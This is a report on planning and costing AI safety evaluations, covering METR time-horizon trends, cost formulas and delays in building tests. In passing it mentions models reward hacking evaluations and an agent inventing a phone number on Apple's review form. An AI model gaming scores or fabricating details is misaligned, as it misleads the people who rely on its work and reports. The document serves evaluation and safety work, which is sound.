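# Budgeting AI safety work while model capabilities keep changing

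## What safety work consists of, and why plans for it go out of date

Safety work on an AI model is the testing and engineering done to find out what harm the model could cause and to make that harm less likely. It takes money, computing time and specialists' hours, which developers and funders have to commit before they know exactly what they will be testing. Companies retrain models, give them new tools and put them to new uses during testing, so a budget that suited the model when it was approved may suit it badly by the time the results arrive.

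### The work and who does it

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Capability evaluations measure ability, such as whether a model can find a security flaw or complete a software project without help. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems), describes one from start to finish. Staff first set up access to the model and learn how it behaves. They then work on elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. They use a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs the loop in which it acts, and to fix failures unrelated to ability. Then they launch the full test, with six independent runs on each task and about a thousand runs in all. The runs should take a day, but the infrastructure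 breaks, tasks need repair, and reviewers have to check for reward hacking, where a model earns the score without doing the work. METR says the whole evaluation round takes one to two weeks or more.

Testers need to know more than what an AI system is able to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways people could lose control of AI systems, distinguishes a system's capability from its propensity, meaning what it tends to do. A system that can complete a harmful task may seldom attempt it, may often fail at it, or may run in a setting where the attempt cannot cause harm. A plan that pays only for capability tests leaves these possibilities unexamined.

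Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail, so that developers can fix the flaws. Unlike an evaluation with a fixed task list, it has no set end point, so in practice somebody has to decide when to stop paying for it.

A safeguard is a measure that reduces harm from a model, such as refusal training, a filter against misuse or a rule about who gets access. Each one takes engineering to build and needs its own testing, preferably in the setting where it will operate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that developers may never have tested a safeguard with the permissions and components of the deployed system.

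Monitoring continues after release because some failures appear only in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI agents relying on outdated information, a failure that pre-deployment tests may miss entirely. Monitoring is therefore a running cost for as long as the model stays in service, unlike an evaluation round, which eventually ends.

Developers control the training and the product, so they are mainly responsible for building safeguards. Outside evaluators provide measurements that are independent of the seller. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes work on assessing the near-term risk of losing control of advanced AI, measuring capabilities, and testing how well automated monitors catch bad behavior. Government institutes also run tests and build tools. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions work by the US standards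 agency NIST on agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes over an AI agent, and a toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute for running agents in isolation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists red-teaming, audits, joint international evaluations, and legally required assessments before deployment. A developer's timetable may therefore depend on outside organizations that have other work waiting. METR says that its limited capacity leads it to skip some releases.

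### What changes while the work is under way

The most obvious change is in the model. Testers often work on a checkpoint, a version saved during training, and the developer keeps training the model afterward. Results from the checkpoint are evidence about the released model only to the extent that the two behave alike, and establishing that takes some further testing. A successor may also arrive quickly. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5.

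A model's deployment context, meaning who uses it, with what tools, for how long and under what supervision, can change without any retraining. A company might connect a chatbot to a code repository, or let an agent run overnight when it used to stop for approval every few minutes. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect safety scores, found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that results from one format do not predict the size of the gap. A planner therefore cannot save money by testing only the bare model and subtracting a standard allowance for the agent built on it. The budget has to cover testing the agent itself.

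Developers use models in their own research before releasing them to the public. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's observation that these unreleased models are more powerful than the public ones. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI.) A plan that counts exposure only from public release therefore starts too late.

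Threats and tests change too. A new method of attack can make last quarter's red-teaming incomplete even if the model and product haven't changed. The *International AI Safety Report* records worries that AI agents may collude or fail together when they interact, with little evidence so far either way. A test list written for single chatbots would not cover this. Old tests also reach saturation, which means they are too easy to distinguish between strong models or rule out a danger. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of METR's task suite, which needs some tasks that a model solves and some that it fails to estimate the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and the upper end of METR's estimate for it was more than ten times the lower end.

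### How fast capability moves

The best-known measure of the pace is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. To calculate it, METR has skilled people attempt most of its tasks, records how long their successful attempts take, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and H is the model's time horizon, the chance of success has the form

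p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = H the chance is one half.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. It also does not mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

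METR's first data, published in March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019. After enlarging its task suite, METR revised its estimates of the recent doubling time in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) to 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. The newest estimate, about 3.6 months, comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR staff published in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports the same figure in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

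From a doubling time one can work out how far the horizon moves during a delay. Call the doubling time D and the delay L. The delay contains L/D doublings, and each multiplies the horizon by two, so the horizon grows by a factor of

2^(L/D).

With D at 3.6 months, a delay of two weeks (0.46 months) contains 0.13 doublings, and the horizon grows about 1.1 times. Six months contain 1.67 doublings, for growth of 3.2 times. Eight months contain 2.22, for 4.7 times. METR's earlier estimates of D give a spread of answers:

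| Delay | D = 196 days (2019–2025) | D = 131 days (since 2023) | D = 3.6 months (November 2026) | D = 89 days (since 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Six months | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Eight months | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 6.7 |

The relevant delay runs from the day the planner fixes an assumption about the model to the day somebody uses the result. A two-week evaluation round adds little to it, but six months of hiring, contracting and task-writing beforehand add a lot if the plan still assumes the model of the first day. If the planner can tolerate the horizon growing by a factor of f, the longest acceptable delay is D × log₂ f, where D is the doubling time. A planner willing to let the horizon grow by half has about two months.

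In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time, D, changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the growth rate. The reanalysis didn't test for the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time.

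A steady trend also hides jumps. Cotra, who works at METR, gives time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6. The horizon thus more than doubled in two and a half months, whereas the formula with a doubling time D of 3.6 months gives a factor of 1.6. Both estimates are noisy, especially the later one, but a team testing a particular model has to deal with that model's jump even if the average trend is steady.

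D itself may shrink during a plan. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate for one developer, based on a deep-access study, and notes that the cause remains uncertain. Benchmark scores and time horizons are different scales, so the 1.9 does not apply directly to D. But halving D would square the growth factor, so growth of 3.2 times in six months would become about 10 times.

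### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score most of them. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several capability measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is hard to check.

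Evidence from inside companies supports the caution. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from METR's measure with OpenAI and Google data on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and Naam argues that the gap is widening. The exact multiples deserve little weight because the comparison converts scores on another index into METR horizons. But a gap that large would be hard to explain by the conversion alone, and it suggests that 3.6 months is a poor guide to how fast a model improves at messy office work.

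Models' weak judgment matters particularly to anyone paying for tests. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest systems were rated "borderline above the bar" on that exercise, though, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. For now, a plan should still budget for people to design the tests, even where models do much of the coding.

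Equal multiples of time horizon can also differ in how hard they are to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A horizon 3.2 times longer does not make a model 3.2 times as capable in any general sense.

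A 3.2-fold increase in time horizon does not make a model 3.2 times as dangerous. The time horizon doesn't measure whether a model would help with a biological weapon, whether it tends to deceive its users or whether its filters work. A model with a long horizon and strict access rules may pose less risk than a weaker one that anyone can run unattended. The growth factor is a rough guide to how quickly evidence about autonomous software work goes out of date. Other dangers need separate measures, and no comparably long data series exists for most of them.

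### What a planner has to decide

Somebody holding a budget still has to settle its total size, its division, its timing and the point at which to revise it.

The growth factor alone does not determine the total cost. Rerunning existing tasks on a new model may cost about the same as before, but writing longer tasks and finding skilled people to attempt them probably costs more each time. In its January 2026 suite, METR had human baselines (the measured performance of skilled people) for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

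Planners have to divide the money among evaluations, red-teaming, safeguards and monitoring. They also have to decide how much to spend on results that describe one checkpoint and how much on things that outlast it, such as trained staff, testing software and a stock of unused tasks. Early tests leave time to fix the problems they find, but the model will change afterward, and tests on something closer to the released product may come too late for fixes.

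Revising plans on a fixed annual date looks too slow, based on the evidence of 2026. On January 14, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. By March 5, after one new model, Cotra judged the forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative". An annual testing plan based on them would have needed revision after seven weeks.

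## Costing an evaluation

If a plan may need revising after seven weeks, its cost estimate should be split into lines so that a planner can change one assumption, such as the price of the model, and keep the rest. The lines for an evaluation are task design, human baselines, elicitation, model runs, specialized hardware, grading, review of transcripts (the records of what the model did) and repairs. Published costs mostly cover the model runs, since evaluators can read those off a bill. They seldom include staff time, which is probably the larger part of the cost of a new test.

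### Tasks and human baselines

*AgentSynth* (2025), a paper on generating test tasks automatically, collected labor figures for hand-written tests. OSWorld, a test of computer use, took about 4.4 hours per task. TheAgentCompany, which simulates jobs at a software company, took 3,000 hours for 175 tasks, or about 17 hours each. *AgentSynth* priced this labor at $2 to $25 an hour, which puts a TheAgentCompany task at $34 to $425. Those wages look far too low for people who can design tests of dangerous abilities. The Decoder reports that METR assumed $150 an hour for expert machine-learning work. At that rate, the same task would cost about $2,600 and all 175 would cost $450,000.

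*AgentSynth* describes a method that generates tasks for about $0.10 each. The method is attractive for practice material but not yet for the main test, given how poorly models did at designing evaluations for METR.

Baselines vary just as widely in price. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a test of web research and document work, put the cost of a baseline for its 110 tasks at $4,950, assuming one person spent three hours on each task at $15 an hour. With two people per task at $150 an hour, the baseline would cost $99,000. Experts may also need to be paid for preparation. For *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgment, the team recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience, paid each for 4 to 16 hours of reading before they began, and had at least two of them attempt each task.

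Some paid attempts yield nothing usable. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR kept 286 baselines from about 460 attempts, after discarding failures, attempts with problems such as the use of banned AI tools, and attempts on tasks outside the study. That is about 1.6 paid attempts for each usable time. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a METR researcher, guessed from memory that the main set of baselines had cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, possibly low hundreds of thousands. Creating the tasks cost even more.

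Rein also said that longer tasks need scarcer and more expensive people, and that those people fail more often. METR's January suite left 26 tasks of eight hours or more unmeasured. Getting one usable baseline for each would cost about $50,000, at $150 an hour and 1.6 attempts per usable baseline. This is a minimum, because it counts every task as exactly eight hours and assumes that people fail no more often on long tasks than on short ones.

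### Set-up and model runs

Most of the cost of elicitation is staff time. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and take it through Apple's review. Setting up the virtual machine, accounts and logging took about eight person-hours and $50 of model use, and the team also did two dry runs. That was for one task, whereas a suite of a hundred tasks needs a scaffold that works on all of them.

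The scaffold also affects the cost of every later run. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), Exgentic spent $22,000 comparing agent set-ups and found that costs on identical tasks varied 33-fold. Spending more did not reliably improve scores. On one web-browsing test, an agent that cost $1,577 reached 40% accuracy, while another with a different model and scaffold reached 42% for $171.

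With the set-up chosen, the cost of the runs is

run cost = N × k × c × m,

where N is the number of tasks, k the number of repeats, c the average cost of one attempt, and m the number of configurations, meaning combinations of model, scaffold and settings. The formula covers model use only. It leaves out task design, baselines, staff time for elicitation, hardware the tasks need, grading, review and repairs.

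*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models once each on 341 tasks that ask for a machine-checked mathematical proof, at a total cost of $125,606, or $41 per attempt. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many agents on shared tests, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, or $1.84 each. METR's usual thousand runs would cost $1,840 at HAL's average and $41,000 at AutoformBench's, so counting runs is a poor way to estimate a budget.

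Nobody knows c before the runs begin, so a planner needs a pilot. A pilot on easy tasks will give too low a figure, because a failing agent often keeps working until it gives up or its money runs out. Failed runs took 61.8% of AutoformBench's spending. They averaged $57 each, against $28 for successful ones. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of long command-line tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra spent an average of $664 on a task it did not solve and $101 on one it did. It is therefore better to estimate the two separately:

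c = p × c_success + (1 − p) × c_failure,

where p is the expected success rate. At Astra's prices, a suite it passes half the time costs about $383 per attempt. A harder suite that it passes a quarter of the time costs about $523, even if the price of a failure stays the same.

The spending limit also matters. Arnal and colleagues capped each attempt at $200, and their software normally prompted an agent to continue if it gave up before spending $20. According to The Decoder, METR let agents spend up to $10,000 on a single task, which was to speed up the training of a small language model. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) found that the number of tokens (units of text) needed to gain another percentage point of success rises about tenfold as agents approach their ceiling. Evaluators can stop well short of that ceiling if they only need to rank models, but to show what a determined user could get out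 of a model, they have to budget for the expensive last percentage points.

Safety testers can't save money by switching to a cheaper model. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a test of AI research and development, recorded average costs from $3.9 to $89.9 per task in mid-2026, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most expensive and scored 0.790, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for less than a fifth of the price. A customer might choose GPT-5.5 for that reason, but a team deciding whether Opus 4.7 is safe has to pay to run Opus 4.7.

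Tasks that involve training models also need processors. A full run of *ResearchGym* (2026), which has agents do machine-learning research, could cost over $300 in model use and about $360 in processor time. One pass of MLE-Bench, built from 75 data-science competitions, needs 1,800 processor-hours. Hugging Face prices those hours at $2,700, about half the total cost.

### Grading, review and repairs

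The price of grading depends on who or what does it. In PaperBench, an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers and is graded on 8,316 criteria. A small model, o3-mini, can grade the whole set for $1,320. The larger o1 would cost about $16,600, twice the $8,000 cost of running the agent. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of web search, estimated $1,812 for collecting the runs and $1,131, or 62% as much, for preparing the grading criteria, checking sources and judging the answers.

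AutoformBench avoids most of this because a proof checker does the grading. But experts with at least PhD-level training first had to write each theorem in a form the checker accepts, and other experts reviewed their work. The $125,606 does not include the cost of that labor.

A person still has to read some of the transcripts. At METR, several people check the runs flagged for reward hacking. An agent submitting an iPhone app made up a phone number for Apple's form. Apple approved the app, and the team running the agent discovered the made-up number only when it read the logs. Transcripts of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so nobody reads all of them, and published cost totals rarely list the cost of the reading that does happen.

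The budget also needs an allowance for repairs. HAL's staff found environmental errors in roughly 40% of runs on two of its tests, and an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of another test. Not every error spoils a run, but if a share f of runs has to be repeated and the reruns break equally often, the cost of runs is multiplied by 1/(1 − f). For example, if 20% of runs have to be repeated, that cost rises by 25%.

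The table applies these unit costs to a hypothetical evaluation with 50 new tasks, each taking a person eight hours. The evaluation runs one model on each task three times with each of two scaffolds, for a total of 300 runs. The hours for elicitation and review, the share of flagged runs, and the 20% breakage rate are assumptions.

| Line | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task design | 50 tasks × 17.1 hours × $150 | $128,000 |
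| Human baselines | 50 tasks × 2 people × 8 hours × $150 | $120,000 |
| Elicitation | 80 staff hours × $150 | $12,000 |
| Model runs | 50 tasks × 3 repeats × $41 × 2 scaffolds | $12,300 |
| Hardware | 300 runs × 8 processor-hours × $2.50 | $6,000 |
| Grading by a model | 62% of model runs | $7,600 |
| Transcript review | 60 flagged runs × 2 readers × ½ hour × $150 | $9,000 |
| Repairs | 25% of runs, hardware and grading | $6,500 |
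| Total | | about $301,000 |

The costs covered by the run-cost formula make up 4% of this total. Testing a second model on the same tasks would cost about $53,000 because the tasks and baselines would already exist, a saving that lasts until the suite is saturated. But if every attempt cost the $664 that Astra spent on unsolved tasks, model runs would come to $199,000 and become the largest expense.

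### What published evaluations bought

| Evaluation | Published cost | What the money bought |
|---|---|---|
| HAL | about $40,000 | 9 models on 9 tests, one attempt per task |
| AutoformBench | $125,606 | 9 models on 341 proof tasks, one attempt each |
| PaperBench | about $9,500 | one agent on 20 papers, with grading |
| MLE-Bench | about $5,500 | one agent on 75 competitions, one attempt each |
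| iPhone app | about $1,000 | one agent, one task |
| C compiler | about $20,000 | a team of agents, one task |

PaperBench's figure uses prices for o1, now an old model, and would need recalculating for a current one. The two single-task tests are what Kapoor and colleagues call open-world evaluations, long, realistic tasks that people judge by studying what the agent did. Anthropic ran the C compiler test. The cost of these tests depends heavily on incidental choices. Building and submitting the iPhone app cost $25. Almost all the rest of the money went on checking whether Apple had replied, because the team had set the agent to check every five minutes instead of the scaffold's usual thirty.

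One success on such a test shows that a model can do the task under favorable conditions, but gives almost no information about how often it would succeed. So $1,000 may be enough to establish that a dangerous ability exists, but one failed run can't rule it out.

Repeating an evaluation multiplies its cost. Hugging Face projects that eight repeats would raise the cost of HAL from $40,000 to about $320,000 and that of a PaperBench evaluation to more than $75,000. Eight repeats of AutoformBench would cost about $1 million. Whether repeats are worth the money depends on how much the outcomes vary. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, an agent's score can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it must succeed on all eight runs of a task. If every attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, the agent would pass all eight attempts on only 1.7% of tasks. The agent must therefore be dependable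 on some tasks and erratic on others, and a single run isn't enough to distinguish them.

Arnal and colleagues found much less variation. They ran two models three times each on 72 of their tasks, and for each model, 69 of the 72 tasks had the same outcome every time. A proof checker probably helps, since the agent can test its work and correct it before submitting. When outcomes vary this little, extra money is better spent on new tasks than on more repeats. A small repeatability trial before the main runs would show how much outcomes vary.

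### Why frontier tests get more expensive

Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, a short paper from the AIES conference on AI and ethics, forecast how run costs grow as models improve. Using METR's published data, Bova regressed the logarithm of an attempt's cost on the logarithm of the human time for the task, separately for each AI model and with an adjustment for the lower cost of failed attempts. The fitted relation has the form

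cost = a × t^(1/d),

where t is the human time, a is a constant, and d is the number of doublings in human time that doubles the cost. Averaged across models, d was about 1. A task that takes a person twice as long costs about twice as much to run.

Bova then defined a "gold standard" evaluation as one whose tasks range from those the model completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time. In the success curve for time horizons, take β = 1 for easy arithmetic. A model with time horizon H then succeeds 90% of the time on tasks of length H/9 and 10% of the time on tasks of length 9H. For a ten-hour horizon, the suite must run from tasks of 67 minutes to tasks of 90 hours. With r tasks for each doubling of length and d = 1, the total run cost is

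C = (a × r / ln 2) × (longest task − shortest task).

When the horizon doubles, the longest and shortest tasks both double in length, and the total cost doubles too. Bova assumed a doubling time of seven months and simulated models from 2025 to 2030. That implies costs rising 3.3-fold a year and about 380-fold over five years, though the paper gives only relative costs, not dollar totals. Kinniment and colleagues now report a doubling time of 3.6 months, or 3.33 doublings a year. At that rate and at constant prices, an attempt at a task at the limit of models' ability costs about ten times as much as it did a year earlier.

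This result depends heavily on d. If a doubling in task length multiplied the cost by 1.5 instead of 2, the cost would rise about fourfold a year. If it multiplied the cost by 2.5, the rise would be about 21-fold. The philosopher Toby Ord asked METR for cost data to see whether agents' cost per hour of human work changes as tasks get longer, and METR replied that the comparison was harder than it looked. Bova's adjustment for failures may also be out of date. Failed attempts typically cost less than successful ones in the data from early 2025, but they cost more in the two 2026 tests described above, perhaps because newer agents keep trying for longer.

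Factors other than task length also raise costs. The average attempt cost $10.8 in the original *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) in July and $48.4 in version 2.0 in October. The tasks and the list of models both changed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the number of model calls per task rose only about 10% and the running time 6%, so most of the increase must have come from longer calls or more expensive models.

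Bova also simulated what happens when money runs short and the evaluator drops the hardest tasks first. With β = 1, half the full budget still covers tasks up to about 4.5 times the horizon, but a tenth covers tasks only up to the horizon. With tenfold growth, a budget that paid for the full range this year would, a year later, pay only for tasks the new model is more likely to pass than fail. Testing on those tasks alone is unlikely to show what the model can do at its best.

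How much this matters in the simulation depends on the scoring. With a difficulty-weighted average of success rates, a reduced budget delayed detection of a dangerous level of ability and sometimes prevented it. Fitting a logistic curve, as METR does, caused no such delay. But that comparison favors the logistic method, because Bova generated the simulated results from a logistic curve. A real model might not follow such a curve on the long tasks that a reduced budget excludes.

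### Why the same ability gets cheaper

By contrast, Cottier reports in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk for the research organization FAR.AI, that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. Cottier does not claim that this pace will last.

The two trends are compatible because Cottier holds the ability fixed and Bova lets it rise. Suppose an agent can barely complete a task today, at a cost of $1,000. A year later, a cheaper model might do the same task for $111 at the slow end of Cottier's range, or for about $1 at the fast end. But the newest model needs testing on tasks ten times as long, at its own price rather than the cheaper model's. Falling prices make it cheaper to repeat old tests and to grade results. They lower the cost of frontier tests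 only if the newest models become cheaper per hour of equivalent human work. If that price halved each year, the cost of frontier tests would grow fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

Falling model prices don't reduce the cost of human baselines. At $150 an hour, one attempt at a 90-hour task costs $13,500. If the time horizon grows tenfold, the matching task takes 900 hours and costs $135,000 per attempt. Few evaluators will pay for many attempts at that price, so estimates will probably replace measured baselines well before running the models becomes unaffordable.

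Cottier thinks that thorough and timely evaluation of frontier models may cost millions of dollars a year, and that the falling price of using a given capability is a reason to spend the money. An ability that only a well-funded laboratory can afford to demonstrate now may soon be available to almost anyone, so testing early, while it is expensive, gives people time to prepare.

### Cheaper tests and what they miss

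Much of the research on cheaper evaluation aims to preserve the ranking of models. By that standard, the savings are large on static tests, where a model answers fixed questions. Hugging Face describes work showing that HELM, a large language-model test, could produce nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computing. Another method cut a 14,000-question test to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. The savings are much smaller for agent tests, where keeping only the tasks that past agents passed 30% to 70% of the time reduces the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. There is no general method of this kind for tests that require training a model.

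Methods that save money by running only some of the tasks are likely to drop the ones that matter most to an evaluator trying to rule out a rare danger. If ten of 14,000 questions would expose a dangerous ability, a random sample of 100 has a 93% chance of including none of them. Choosing tasks by past pass rates can be worse than choosing at random. In AutoformBench, GPT-6 Astra solved 66 tasks that all eight other models failed. A filter that dropped tasks those eight models had failed would have removed all 66. Astra would still have come first, but its lead over the runner-up would have been four tasks instead of 70. The 125 tasks that at most one model solved took 52.3% of the spending, which makes them an obvious target for savings, but they include all 66 that only Astra solved.

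Stopping runs early has a similar weakness. *EarlyEval* (2026) trains a program to predict from an agent's behavior whether it will succeed, and halts the run once the prediction passes a confidence threshold. This saved many steps while preserving success rates and rankings. It could save a lot on long tasks, where failed runs use most of the money. But a program trained on ordinary successes may miss an unusual one. Arnal and colleagues tried Claude Opus 5 with two scaffolds and found 20 tasks that it solved only with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In 18 of them, the model had followed the same mathematical approach with the other scaffold but stopped too soon.

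Cheap screening gives every model an inexpensive test and reserves the full one for those that do well. This works well for ranking, since the weak models don't need precise scores. In a safety evaluation, however, a poor result on the cheap test may only reflect poor elicitation. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six of 230 AutoformBench tasks in a single request, with no tools and no chance to revise. With the full agent set-up, it solved 163. A screen based on the single request would have cleared a very capable model. Screening is still useful if a strong result is treated as grounds for immediate concern and a weak one as inconclusive.

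Sharing results saves money without weakening any individual test. Hugging Face points out that a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same models on the same tasks, and proposes a common format so that they can reuse one another's data. Full transcripts are much more useful to share than final scores, because a second team can search them for behavior the first team wasn't looking for. But a shared result applies only to the model version, scaffold and spending limit that produced it, and reusing a negative result doesn't count as another attempt to find the danger.

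Whether tasks are published also affects what an evaluation costs. Kapoor and colleagues note that test questions often leak into training data, after which a high score may no longer reflect the ability the test was meant to measure. METR keeps some of its tasks private and, when it tests open-source models on them, looks for computing providers that retain no data. Private tasks stay useful for longer, but fewer organizations can share the expense of making them.

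## Where evaluation work has run late or been overtaken

A cost estimate assumes that the work will go roughly to plan. Evaluators report that some of their work took longer than anyone had allowed for. Other work finished on schedule, but by then developers had released stronger models or people had changed how they used the models. Extra staff can speed up slow work, but they can't prevent these changes.

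### Slow execution

The thousand runs in a time-horizon evaluation take about a day in theory, but the whole round takes at least one to two weeks because of set-up, elicitation, restarts and checks for reward hacking. With an unreleased model, METR's staff have to set up access controls and debug unfamiliar behavior in its API before elicitation can begin. After the runs, they check whether the model had enough tokens to finish, search for reward hacking both automatically and by hand, and decide on any changes to the scores.

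The day covers only the runs and the two weeks cover everything, so the difference isn't an overrun, but a planner who budgeted for the runs alone would underestimate the total time by a factor of about fourteen. The UK AI Security Institute avoids this mistake by planning for the other work too. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* allows a few days for the lightest tier of automated tests, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, which is close to METR's experience. The institute allows one to two weeks for tests with manual elicitation and some expert red-teaming, and several weeks for full red-teaming, which may include studies of human users. It calls these tiers its "ideal end state", so the figures are targets and don't show how long the heavier tests take in practice.

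Waiting for an evaluation to start can add more delay than the evaluation itself. METR warns of a possible "significant gap" between starting a measurement and publishing it. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a time-horizon estimate included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Some of these estimates may be missing because METR gives priority to evaluations that feed into assessments of risk from autonomous AI, not because its work is slow. In either case, a developer or funder can't count on an outside evaluator's result arriving in time for a decision.

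Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that HELM, a large test of language models, could take months to cover a new model because a university ran it with volunteer engineers. HELM also prompted every model the same way, without the dialogue format Anthropic had trained Claude to expect, so the results for Claude were misleading as well as late.

Anthropic expected an outside audit by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous capabilities, to be straightforward. The company ended up providing full-time scientific and engineering help, which took people away from its internal evaluations. The auditors had kept details of their method to themselves to protect the audit's integrity. When Anthropic read the final report, it realized that its staff could have helped the auditors find more concerning behavior. A budget for an outside evaluation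 therefore needs to include the developer's staff time as well as payment to the auditor.

### Slow construction

Building a test can take far longer than running it. The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a multiple-choice test of social bias, took eight people six months to build, or about two person-years of work. Anthropic couldn't find a working open-source version to run on Claude, so one of its best engineers spent an uninterrupted week writing and testing one. In all, Anthropic spent months implementing BBQ and comparing it with similar tests before it was satisfied that BBQ measured bias well.

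Some models scored 0 on BBQ, which means no bias, and Anthropic staff at first took this as progress. One of BBQ's main developers, who worked at the company, asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and they weren't. A team without such a colleague might have acted on the score, so a plan to adopt somebody else's test should include some time from a person who knows it well.

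Anthropic tried to use BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tests from more than 450 contributors, but dropped it without putting any of it into regular use. Installing it took significant engineering, running all of it was too slow, and some of the tests had bugs. Finding a bug in its cut-down version of BBQ showed Anthropic that it would have to put more work into BBQ itself. A selection of 23 hard tasks came out four months after BIG-bench's release, but Anthropic had already begun work on the full set.

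*The Evals Gap* (2024), from Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI models for safety, estimates more generally that one suite of high-quality evaluations can occupy a small research team full-time for several months, and that running it is often only about 10% of the total effort. This estimate is based on experience rather than recorded hours, but the BBQ figures are consistent with it. If the team needs three months and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 1.8 during construction, so the designers have to plan for a model that doesn't exist yet.

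Repairs to a test can continue long after its release. Apollo gives the example of SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software problems, a significant number of which turned out to be underspecified or impossible to solve. Producing a corrected version, SWE-bench Verified, required hiring many skilled engineers to check the problems by hand.

Moving a published test to new software is also slow. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe eight months of maintaining inspect_evals, a shared collection of more than 70 evaluations. Volunteers work in five-week cohorts of five to ten engineers under one project manager. They spend a week on onboarding, write a plan for review, then build and check the test. The five weeks cover only reimplementing a test that someone else has already designed.

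Much of the trouble comes from checking that a copied evaluation matches the original. The maintainers run strong models on part of the test and expect scores within 5% of the published ones. Larger differences are "fairly common", because papers often leave out settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the original code may have bugs. People have to repeat the manual tests whenever the code changes, which Abbas and colleagues describe as a substantial overhead. To limit the cost, contributors often spend at most $100 or check only a random 10–20% of the data, but such a small sample may miss rare but important cases.

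METR has had to do similar maintenance. In its January 2026 update, it removed 15 of its 170 tasks and revised another 53, so 40% of the suite needed changes within a year of METR first publishing results from it. Typical reasons were confusing instructions, scoring errors and tasks that were easy to reward-hack. METR also moved from its own testing software to Inspect, the UK institute's system, and ran five models on both to see whether the change affected scores. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better on the old system.

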